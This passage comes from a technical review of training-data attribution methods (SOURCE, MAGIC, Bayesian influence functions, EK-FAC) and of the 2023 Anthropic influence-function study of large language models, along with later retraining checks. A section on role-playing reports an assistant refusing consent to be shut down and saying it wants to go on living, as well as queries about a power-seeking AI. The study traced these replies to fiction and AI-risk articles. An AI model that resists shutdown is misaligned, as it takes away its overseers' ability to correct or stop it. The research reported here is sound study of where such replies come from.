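Their own method, SOURCE, needs only a handful of saved checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and the average curvature as constant within each one. Consider a segment of K steps with learning rate η, and a direction with curvature h. Apart from the factor 1/N, the example's average gradient in that direction gets multiplied by

(1 − e^(−ηKh)) / h,

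and any change from earlier segments gets multiplied by e^(−ηKh). SOURCE applies these two formulas segment by segment and adds up what reaches the end of training.

The table shows both quantities for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, next to an ordinary damped inverse with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1.

| Curvature h | Multiplier within the segment | Damped inverse, 1/(h + 0.1) | Share of earlier changes that survives |
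|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 9.09 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 37% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.005% |

The second and third columns are close, so SOURCE with a single segment is roughly a damped influence function. The comparison also gives a reason to choose a particular λ, which the usual method lacks.

Dividing training into several segments makes it possible to attribute a model's behaviour to one stage, such as the pretraining that came before fine-tuning. Influence functions require pooling the data from both stages and assuming that the final parameters are optimal for all of it.

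In practice, SOURCE estimates curvature with EK-FAC, which has no negative eigenvalues. In its estimates, early changes can therefore persist or fade but not grow, unlike in the example with a curvature of −1. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC.

SOURCE was tested on models with up to 120 million parameters, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). With scores from a single trained model, it beat influence functions, TRAK and TracIn on every task. With scores averaged over ten models, it beat them on every task except CIFAR-10. When only one example was removed at a time, correlations dropped sharply for all the methods, as expected from the noise in retraining.

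In two further experiments, Bae and colleagues tested whether the path of training matters. In the first, they corrupted 30% of the labels or targets in two datasets and trained for only three epochs. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten on converged models, and SOURCE did best. In the second, they trained a network on digits rotated by four different angles and then on digits rotated by a fifth. They asked which images from the first stage affected the final network's predictions for the fifth angle. SOURCE again did well, and its scores from one model usually beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten models. Its advantage was largest where the final parameters contain the least information about the training run, which supports the idea that ignoring the path causes real error in influence functions.

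### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. Most attribution methods try to predict how a newly trained model would behave on average if the data changed, but MAGIC predicts how one specific model would have turned out with the same initialization, data order and other random choices. Retraining after a removal then gives a single correct result to compare with the prediction, so run-to-run noise no longer limits the test.

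The algorithm starts from the gradient of the query's loss at the end of training and goes back one step at a time. At each step it does two things:

1. It computes how the weight of each example in that batch affected the query through that update, and adds the result to the example's score.
2. It converts the gradient with respect to the state after the update into a gradient with respect to the state before it.

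The state includes any running averages that the optimizer keeps, so the method also works for Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. To save memory, the algorithm stores only a few states at a time and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets containing 1% of the training data and retrained with everything else fixed. MAGIC's average LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B to follow instructions by training small added matrices. There, MAGIC's average LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also on the right scale, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by at least a factor of ten. MAGIC's LDS fell as the removed share rose to 20%, because its predictions are linear extrapolations.

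The comparison with MAGIC makes EK-FAC and TRAK look worse than they are for their intended purposes. When the seed is fixed, a method must also predict the quirks of that single run, and a method that uses only the final checkpoint is unlikely to predict them. These quirks would mostly cancel in an average over many seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC over seeds would also estimate the average effect, but this requires another backward pass for each seed.

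Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for CIFAR-10. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for a single query, but their running time barely rises with the number of queries, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. At 1,000 queries, MAGIC would take about 250 hours.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by using the fact that differentiation is linear. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores. If many queries depend on similar training examples, a few well-chosen sums contain most of the information. The individual queries' scores can then be estimated with one additional forward pass per sum. If the measured sums capture 81% of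 the squared length of a query's score vector, the estimated scores should correlate at about 0.9 with the full MAGIC scores. On a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters, the paper's two algorithms outperformed the alternatives with the same amount of compute.

### Smoothness and the length of the run

An exact derivative is useful for predicting the effect of a change only if it stays roughly constant over that change. Suppose that removing a share δ of an example changes the query's loss by 0.001 × sin(1000δ). The derivative at δ = 0 is exactly 1, so the predicted change from full removal is 1, but the true change is never larger than 0.001.

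Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. They acknowledge that many standard training routines are not smooth and that finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple workaround is to use a model already trained for a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then omit what the model learned from the data in those steps.

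*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel et al., 2026) tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single-operation facts, verbal procedures and code. The test consisted of 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that did not appear in the training data.

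MAGIC failed on a model with 86 million parameters over the full run of 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with every step backwards, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Growth of 0.45% per step compounds to a factor of roughly 10⁵⁹ over the run, far beyond the single-precision limit of about 10³⁸. Lee and colleagues then capped the derivative's size during the backward pass. This made all the scores finite, but they were no longer exact derivatives, and the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each figure comes from only 12 retrained subsets, too few to exclude a moderate correlation.

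MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, ranging from one that solved none of the 200 test problems to one that solved 174. They trained each for another 100 steps on new data and applied MAGIC only to those steps. For each window, they repeated the training 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the data each time. The median LDS was 0.86 in the window where the skill first appeared and at least 0.99 in the other three. A simple dot product of gradients at one checkpoint scored close to zero in the same kind of test.

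Validity also depended on the training recipe. In the 86-million-parameter model, windows with 512 text blocks per step scored between 0.90 and 0.99. A window of 400 steps scored −0.08, and one with 64 blocks per step scored 0.08. These experiments kept the amount of data fixed, so smaller batches also meant more steps, and the results don't show which caused the failure. Making training smoother can also hurt the model's performance. When Lee and colleagues increased the optimizer's damping, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 189 for the original recipe.

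Even accurate scores applied only to the run for which they were computed. When Lee and colleagues scored the same text blocks under a different seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlations with the original scores were between −0.01 and 0.09. A developer choosing data for a new training run would learn almost nothing from such a ranking.

Patterns at the level of whole formats did carry over. Worked examples and single-operation facts appeared at 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal rate in both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. In a separate experiment, a model trained without any worked examples solved no test problems, while one trained without the same amount of random data solved 148. However, the test problems used the format of the worked examples, so removing those examples may have deprived the model of the format as well as the arithmetic.

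### Where the remaining error comes from

Deng and colleagues measured the sources of error in methods that unroll training. They estimated the effect of leaving an example out of one update and then continuing the run as before. They found that much of the error came from assuming the wrong optimizer. Earlier formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most modern models train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a measure of its recent gradients, so removing an example also changes the size of later steps. They derived a formula that follows AdamW's updates, and compared both it and the SGD formula with retraining.

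The table gives the Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they reported for each model.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
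| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. For the convolutional network at the highest learning rate, matching the optimizer raised the correlation sixfold, but only to 0.09. Deng and colleagues explain that each step adds a linearization error that grows with step size, and these errors accumulate until the end of training. As a result, estimates were better for examples the model saw near the end. This agrees with MAGIC's success over short windows.

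Some of the error attributed to linearization may instead come from the efficient starting formula, which replaces the Hessian with products of gradients. MAGIC does not use this approximation. A low learning rate may also make the test easier, because the model's parameters change less overall and its response stays closer to linear.

Users may be able to identify unreliable scores without retraining. Deng and colleagues derived a per-example error estimate that needs only the original training run. Its rank correlation with the actual error in the predicted parameters was 0.83 to 0.89.

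### Bayesian influence functions

A different way to avoid inverting the Hessian is to look at many models near the trained one. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, draw parameters θ at random with a probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²).

Parameters are more likely if they fit the training data well and lie close to the trained parameters θˢ. The constant γ sets how strongly the distribution concentrates around θˢ. For each draw, one records the loss on every training example and query. The influence of a training example z on a query q is the covariance of their losses across the draws.

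The covariance comes from a short calculation. Removing a small weight δ from z multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(δL(z, θ)), up to normalization, so models that fit z badly become more likely. Differentiating the average loss on q with respect to δ gives

average of L(q, θ)L(z, θ) − average of L(q, θ) × average of L(z, θ),

which is the covariance of the two losses. If models that fit z badly also tend to fit q badly, the covariance is positive, and removing z should raise the loss on q.

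When the training loss is a quadratic bowl with its minimum at θˢ, the draws follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix (NH + γI)⁻¹. If the losses on z and q are also close to linear over the region the draws cover, their covariance is

(1/N) ∇L(q, θˢ)ᵀ (H + (γ/N)I)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

This is the ordinary damped influence estimate with λ = γ/N. The two methods differ when the loss is not quadratic.

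Sampling and inverting the Hessian give different results in flat directions. Suppose the total training loss along one direction is θ⁴. Its curvature is zero at θ = 0, so the Hessian has no inverse there. But the loss rises steeply further out, which limits the variance of the draws to about 0.34 even without γ. If the losses on z and q each have a slope of 1 in that direction, the influence is also about 0.34. In a direction that stays flat however far one goes, only γ limits the spread of the draws, so it does the same job as damping.

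A Bayesian influence function estimates how the average query loss over nearby, well-fitting models would change if training example z had less weight. MAGIC instead follows one actual training run, while an ordinary influence estimate approximates the proximal Bregman response of one trained network. The Bayesian estimate depends on γ and on a temperature that controls how widely the sampled models spread. Kreer and colleagues say that there is no rigorous rule yet for choosing either.

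Kreer and colleagues sample nearby models by continuing gradient descent from the trained parameters with added random noise. In retraining tests with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, their method matched EK-FAC to within the margin of error, doing slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. Both methods beat TRAK and gradient similarity, but EK-FAC was about five times faster than the sampling method. When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, their method scored below EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

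The method's main attraction is speed in larger models, because it doesn't have to fit and invert matrices for each layer. For the largest Pythia models, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries, token by token. But Kreer and colleagues did not retrain these models, so nobody knows whether the scores are accurate for models this large.

The number of draws also limits how small an influence the method can detect. With 2,000 independent draws, two unrelated losses would have a sample correlation of around 0.02 by chance, and the loss on most training examples probably has a weaker correlation than that with the loss on a given query. Successive draws from the same chain are not independent, which usually makes chance correlations larger.

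### What non-convexity does and does not prevent

Fixing every random choice in training removes the need for a single minimum, because training then produces exactly one network for each set of weights on the training examples. MAGIC's results show that the network's response to these weights can also be close to linear when 1% of the data is removed. Non-convexity alone therefore doesn't rule out accurate attribution. If an estimate computed at the final parameters fails on the same kind of network, it must be either a poor approximation of this response or an estimate of a different quantity.

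Negative curvature can still make the estimates less accurate by making small changes grow during training. In plain gradient descent, positive curvature above 2/η can do the same, even when the loss is convex. Either could have contributed to the overflow in the arithmetic model. For now, retraining on a sample of altered datasets, as Lee and colleagues did for each of their windows, is the reliable way to check whether a particular run is close enough to linear.

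## The 2023 study of language models: method, accuracy check and findings

Before 2023, the largest networks anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used EK-FAC to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One aim, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), was to find out whether a model's outputs rely on memorization or on more sophisticated processing. For example, if a model produces a plea not to be shut down, the text might be a near-copy of one training passage or draw on many. The training sequences that most influenced the plea provide evidence of which explanation is right.

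### Models and queries

The study covered four pretrained language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic developed them for research, and they are separate from the models behind its commercial assistant, Claude.

Each query consists of a prompt and a completion, such as "The first President of the United States was" and "George Washington". The study estimates how training examples, which are sequences of 512 tokens, affect the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Other queries involve arithmetic, programming, translation, famous quotations and role-playing, and an AI assistant wrote the completions for many of these.

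A positive score means that removing the sequence would make the completion less likely and adding another copy would make it more likely. A score of 0.1 predicts that one extra copy would raise the completion's probability by about 11%, and a score of 1 predicts that it would multiply the probability by 2.7. Grosse and colleagues looked only for sequences with positive scores.

The 2023 study computed influence only for the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. It treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, and acknowledged that this probably misses some influence.

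The damping λ in each layer is a tenth of the average eigenvalue that EK-FAC estimates for that layer. It reduces the movement of the parameters by 9% in a direction with average curvature and by 91% in a direction with a hundredth of that curvature. A fixed λ can become larger relative to the curvature as a model's predictions grow more confident, but this λ doesn't, because it scales with the curvature.

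### Which training sequences they searched

Grosse and colleagues could not compute gradients for the whole pretraining corpus, so they narrowed the search in two ways.

One method was *TF-IDF filtering*, a standard text-search technique that scores each training sequence by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words. The researchers kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and computed influence only for those. This works well for finding near-copies of the query, but it misses influential sequences that share the query's ideas and not its words. It also makes queries hard to compare, since their influential sequences can differ just because the filter selected different candidates.

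The other was *query batching*, which scores unfiltered sequences against many queries at once. A training sequence's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one only has to compute it once, provided that all the queries' gradients fit in memory. To make them fit, Grosse and colleagues multiplied each query's gradient by the inverse curvature matrix and compressed the result into a matrix of rank 32. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this reduces the memory needed by a factor of about 100. The compression had a negligible effect on the scores.

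To decide how many unfiltered sequences to scan, the researchers estimated how many it would take to find ten as influential as the top ten from TF-IDF filtering. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, so they scanned at least 10 million sequences (about 5 billion tokens). *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes a later search of more than 160 billion tokens, without filtering or subsampling, for a model with 8 billion parameters.

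Matching the TF-IDF results doesn't mean that the search found the most influential sequences in the corpus, and Grosse and colleagues think it probably missed some. Their own statistics suggest that the difference could be large. For a query about shutdown, they fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.28 to the highest scores. If that pattern continued, searching ten times as much data would typically raise the top score about sixfold. (The formula printed in the preprint would give a factor of 2.7, but it doesn't fit their statement that the standard deviation is infinite.)

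Some high-scoring sequences owed nearly all their influence to a few tokens and often seemed irrelevant to the query. Grosse and colleagues marked these as spurious and usually left them out of the examples they displayed. They say it is unclear whether such sequences reflect an error in the algorithm or genuine influence. If the influence is genuine, the displayed examples make influence look more meaningful than it is.

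### The accuracy check

Retraining these models without individual sequences would have been far too expensive, so Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the PBRF. They used five small networks and one language model:

- networks with two hidden layers, trained on Concrete, Energy, MNIST and FashionMNIST
- a ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10
- the language model with 810 million parameters.

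For each small network, the 2023 study used a test example and 500 random training examples. It estimated the influence of each training example with EK-FAC, LiSSA and the plain gradient dot product, then optimized the PBRF and computed the Pearson correlation between the PBRF results and each set of estimates. It repeated this for ten test examples and averaged the correlations. The language model test was similar and used five queries.

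Grosse and colleagues present the correlations and run times only in charts. In every test, EK-FAC and LiSSA both agreed with the PBRF better than the gradient dot product did, and EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA. For ten queries, EK-FAC was much faster than LiSSA, even including the time to fit its matrices. The paper describes the difference as "orders of magnitude" in one place and at least one order of magnitude in another. The difference grows with the number of queries.

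Including curvature also changed which sequences ranked as most influential. One test ranked a sample of 100,000 sequences by their influence on the completion "the Consumer Price Index" after a prompt about measuring inflation. The top 50 under EK-FAC included 36 sequences that contained a keyword from the query, compared with 10 under the gradient dot product.

Grosse and colleagues did not compare their estimates for the 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameter models with the PBRF, although the most striking findings come from the largest. Their narrower checks on that model showed that compressing the query gradients barely changed its scores, and that the method could trace famous quotations to training sequences that contain them. The estimates for the largest model also relied on splitting each layer's curvature matrices into two blocks, which changed the scores only slightly on the 810 million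 parameter model.

Even for the model they did check, the test provides little evidence of accuracy on the sequences that matter most. The findings rest on the top few hundred of several million sequences, roughly the top 0.01%, and a random sample of 500 would usually contain none of these. If the language model test also used random sequences, it measured accuracy on ordinary ones. The PBRF values used as the reference were uncertain too, because Grosse and colleagues approximated them with many optimization steps and could not be confident of solving the PBRF accurately in a large model.

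Grosse and colleagues also say that they did not address how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they ultimately want to understand.

### How concentrated influence is

A few sequences had much more influence than the rest, but no single sequence dominated. For eight queries on the largest model, Grosse and colleagues examined the top 500 scores among 5 million sequences. For most queries, a power law described these scores best, so very high scores were rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. A statistical test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries. On the 22 billion parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

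Few sequences scored above 0.1, and none scored above 1 for these eight queries. A completion such as the refusal to be shut down is several sentences long, so learning it from scratch would require a far larger increase in log-probability. The researchers concluded that the model had learned such responses from a great many sequences together. Apart from famous quotations, they also found no clear case in which the assistant had copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph.

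To check that the method could detect memorization, the researchers used six famous passages as queries. The top results always contained the exact passage. For part of the Gettysburg Address, the top sequence was a copy of the speech, which scored 0.452. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, it was a book review that quotes the line, which scored only 0.009.

The second of these scores weakens the argument from low scores, because it shows that a low top score is compatible with memorization. The model has almost certainly memorized Tolstoy's line, but it probably predicts the line so confidently that one more copy in the training data would barely change the prediction. The better evidence against copying is that TF-IDF filtering, which is good at finding near-copies, found none.

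The argument also depends on the absolute size of the scores. The accuracy check did not test this, because Pearson correlation is insensitive to scale. Some scores for the smallest model are clearly too large. For a word problem about a babysitter's pay, the model's highest-scoring sequence was a text about a German politician. Its score of 9.924 would mean that one more copy of the text makes the correct solution about 20,000 times as likely.

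### More abstract matches in larger models

Influential sequences are more abstractly related to the query in larger models, which Grosse and colleagues describe as one of their most consistent findings. In the smallest model, these sequences often share only a few words with the query, while in the largest they tend to share its topic or the kind of reasoning it needs. The table shows some of the paper's examples.

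| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word problem about selling clips to friends | Legal text about clips that secure an elevator car | Calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
| Binary search program with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | Binary search program in Java |
| Joke answer that names Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions | Satire about Brexit |
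| Proposal that an AI trade some harmlessness for helpfulness | Passage that contains the phrase "a race to the bottom" | Article on designing an AI agent's objectives |

The sequences shown are not always the top results. For the clips problem, Grosse and colleagues skipped five sequences for the smallest model and showed the second for the largest, whose top sequence solved a trigonometry problem. The Java program ranked third. For the joke about Bieber, they looked at the top 50 sequences for each of these two models. All of the smallest model's sequences contained keywords from the query, while the largest model's included political satire, fake news articles and parodies.

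Grosse and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to summarize the top six sequences for seven queries and describe how each related to the query. The workers judged most of the sequences relevant, but their notes show exceptions to the trend. For the question about the first US president, four of the smallest model's six sequences mentioned George Washington, compared with two of the largest model's. The largest model's top sequence was about the television series *Doctor Who*. The workers' lists include sequences that Grosse and colleagues would have marked as spurious. Grosse and colleagues note that even the smallest model's influential sequences often contain the information needed for simple factual queries.

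The trend is clearer for reasoning and role-playing, where the differences are too large to be explained by the choice of examples. Some of the trend could still come from errors in the estimates. The smallest model's lists contain many irrelevant sequences with very high scores, and if EK-FAC makes larger errors in that model, its influential sequences would look less meaningful than they are.

### Influence across languages

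To test whether influence crosses languages, Grosse and colleagues took two English queries, one about shutdown and one about what water is made of. For each model, they found the ten English sequences with the most influence on each query. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same English sequences again.

The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. This suggests that larger models can apply more of what they learn in one language to another, although the evidence is limited to two queries and ten sequences for each.

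The finding about influence across languages is also not fully independent of the previous one. A sequence that is influential because it contains the words "continue existing" would have little influence on a query in Korean, but one about the fear of death might have some. If larger models match sequences by topic, some influence across languages should follow.

### Distribution over layers

EK-FAC treats layers as independent, so each sequence's score is the sum of a separate contribution from each layer. Grosse and colleagues averaged these contributions over the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 queries. In the largest model, the lower, middle and upper layers contributed almost equally.

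Influence was spread less evenly across layers for individual types of query. It came mostly from the upper layers for simple facts and memorized quotations, and mostly from the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation. Influence on role-playing queries also came mostly from the middle layers, with some from the lower and upper ones.

Restricting the calculation to one part of the network changed which sequences ranked highest. For the query about measuring inflation, the top sequences for the lower and upper layers both contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top sequence for the middle layers discussed several other economic indicators, such as consumer confidence and the trade deficit, but didn't contain that phrase. Grosse and colleagues infer that the middle layers are responsible for the most abstract generalization. They also warn that computing influence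 only for the last layer, a common shortcut, is likely to miss important patterns.

The even spread of average influence across layers is weaker evidence about the model than the differences between queries, because the method itself may produce some of the evenness. Multiplying by the inverse curvature matrix rescales each layer's gradients, and the damping rule adapts to each layer's curvature, so a layer with small gradients can contribute as much as one with large gradients. This rescaling affects every query in the same way, so it can't explain why facts and arithmetic depend on different layers.

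### The order of phrases

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the influential sequences for a query about the first president consistently mentioned the presidency before Washington's name. They tested this pattern with invented facts, which the model could not have learned already. One query had the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff". They wrote synthetic training sequences and computed the influence each would have if added to the training data, which requires only the sequence's gradient.

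Sequences that mentioned the presidency before the name had consistently high influence, even when the wording varied. Sequences that put the name first had much less influence, though more than the near-zero level the abstract describes. Their remaining influence appears to come from the name alone, since deleting the words about the presidency from one of these sequences left its influence unchanged. A query about a fictional substance called gleem showed the same pattern.

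The effect also appeared in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 sequences had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, the score fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. Subtracting this leaves the part of the score that depends on the English text, which fell from 0.096 to 0.010, about a factor of ten.

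Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation. A model's lower layers are the first to process a name in the input, while its upper layers form the detailed prediction when the name is the output. These layers don't share weights, so a training step that improves the prediction of "Zorald Pfaff" after a description doesn't directly improve how the model processes the same name as an input.

This finding is less vulnerable than the others to errors in scale or to the partial search, because each comparison changes only one thing within a single model. But influence estimates describe only small changes around the trained parameters. Grosse and colleagues point out that full training might generalize across word orders through nonlinear processes that the estimates don't capture.

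### Role-playing and statements about shutdown

In one query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses and says it wants to go on living and learning. Grosse and colleagues wanted to know whether such replies come from imitating the training data or from something more like planning.

In the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with the human crew to stay. The next was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The smallest model's top sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply, but covered subjects like the Anglican Church in colonial America. For two other queries, in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI or planned to make as many paperclips as possible, the largest model's top sequences were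 almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

The researchers concluded that the model was imitating, at an abstract level, stories and descriptions of how such characters behave. If the model had planned its replies, they would have expected to find influential sequences about complex plans, and they found none. They call this only weak evidence against planning, because a model might learn to plan from so many sequences that none of them ranks highly. They favor imitation because it is the simpler explanation.

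The lists are more mixed than the best examples suggest. The largest model's ten most influential sequences for the shutdown query include conversations with robots and an argument about consent to medical procedures, but also a story about a disputed truck sale and a commentary on an intelligence report about terrorism. The list supports the claim that related fiction contributed to the reply, but it doesn't show how much, since each sequence contributes very little.

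### Limits that the study states

The queries about shutdown and paperclips come from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretrained models. Their results concern why a response was available to the model before fine-tuning, and can't explain why the assistant gave that response instead of another. For example, the influence scores can't show whether fine-tuning made the refusal to be shut down more or less likely. Grosse and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be harder to analyse, because its outcome depends heavily on how the optimizer arrives at one of many possible solutions, which current influence methods don't model.

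The assistant was also larger than any of the four models, so the scores show which sequences would make a smaller model more likely to produce text that a larger one wrote. Influence patterns changed so much with size that Grosse and colleagues are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the larger model.

The researchers also expect influence functions to miss some of what happens in training. The Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, so it can't represent learning that requires several layers to change together. Their example is the formation of *induction heads*, attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A training sequence that mattered because it helped a mechanism like this form could have an influence score close to zero.

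## What later experiments say about the 2023 findings

Most of the 2023 findings come from reading the training sequences at the top of an influence ranking. These rankings estimate the PBRF, so they describe only the trained model. Claims about where a behaviour came from also concern a model that never saw those sequences, so testing them requires retraining or some other intervention. Researchers have since run several such experiments, mostly on much smaller models or on fine-tuning.

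### Whether the top examples contain what the model learned from

Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models small enough to train more than once. They chose properties that they could filter out of a corpus, such as a grammatical construction, and tested each one in four steps:

1. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that have the property.
2. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong, since the full model presumably learned to answer these from the removed sentences.
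3. Rank a sample of about 5 million training sentences by their influence on each of these queries.
4. Count how many of the top ten are among the sentences that the filter removed.

For grammar, each query is a pair of nearly identical sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A model gets the query right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which should cancel the influence on what the two sentences share.

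The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The table shows the results for a 356-million-parameter model trained on the largest set. The last three columns give the average share of the top ten that came from the removed sentences.

| Construction | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Queries kept | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
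|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
| Wh-questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% |

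K-FAC did best on all four constructions. Gradient similarity did much better than TrackStar on wh-questions, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe gradient similarity as consistently the weakest method.

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were more loosely related to the query. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could also help, because it links a boy with "his". If such sentences did contribute, 30% understates how good the ranking for reflexives is. But nobody retrained the model without them, so the experiment can't show whether they contributed or only resemble the query.

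BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, did better than K-FAC on reflexives, finding removed sentences 100% of the time. It matched K-FAC on wh-questions and did worse on the other two constructions. BM25 would have got this perfect score on reflexives whatever the model had learned. The two sentences in a reflexive query differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting their BM25 scores amounts to searching for the correct pronoun, and the filter had removed every sentence that contained a reflexive pronoun.

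For reflexives and wh-questions, K-FAC's precision was only slightly higher on queries the model had learned from the removed sentences than on those it had not learned. This is more worrying, because a ranking that finds the right kind of sentence in both cases partly reflects similarity to the query.

The subtraction also makes the test easier than ordinary attribution. Without it, using only the correct sentence, K-FAC did about as well on existential "there" and wh-questions but much worse on reflexives and negative polarity items. The 2023 rankings also used a single completion without subtraction, so they resemble this harder condition.

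### How much the filtering experiment can settle

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed. The full and filtered models started from the same parameters but saw their data in different orders, so they could disagree on some queries by chance. One can estimate how often this happened by counting the queries that only the filtered model got right. If filtering had no effect, there would be about as many that only the full model got right.

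For existential "there", only the full model was right on 69 queries, and only the filtered model was right on one. For negative polarity items, the counts were 33 and one. Chance can't explain much of either difference. For reflexives, the counts were 354 and 103, so up to about 100 of the 354 queries may have little to do with the removed sentences.

The filters also made errors. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences that the wh-question filter selected had the construction, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it. The 50.4% figure for wh-questions therefore depends on labels that are often wrong.

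The influence scores were also computed differently from the 2023 scores, with plain K-FAC instead of EK-FAC, gradients compressed by random projection, and vectors scaled to length 1. The switch to K-FAC hardly matters, since K-FAC and EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 when nothing else changed. The scaling matters more because it removes the size of the effect, so the experiment can test which sentences rank highly but not whether a score of 0.1 means what the 2023 study took it to mean.

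On 16 query pairs for each construction, scores computed with query batching, the compression method the 2023 study used to fit many queries in memory, had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from random projections. This doesn't directly contradict Grosse and colleagues' finding that their compression made a negligible difference, because the random projections could be the source of the discrepancy. Precision in the top ten was at most six percentage points below the best alternative, so the two methods can rank most sentences differently and still place similar kinds of sentences at the top.

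### Facts, and texts that state them

The 2023 study found that even the smallest model's influential sequences often contained the information needed for simple factual queries. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the correct answer first in three different phrasings. The filtered model's training data left out every sentence that named both entities of a fact the full model knew. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, it also left out the sentences that named only one.

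Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus, the full model answered 659 correctly, and the filtered model still answered 398 of these correctly. It may have picked some answers because they were generally likely, or learned them from sentences that the filter missed. The filtered model got the other 261 wrong, but it correctly answered 158 that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, a model trained on few mentions of "Warsaw" is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the 261 losses may be similar side effects, so that figure probably overstates how many facts depended on the removed sentences.

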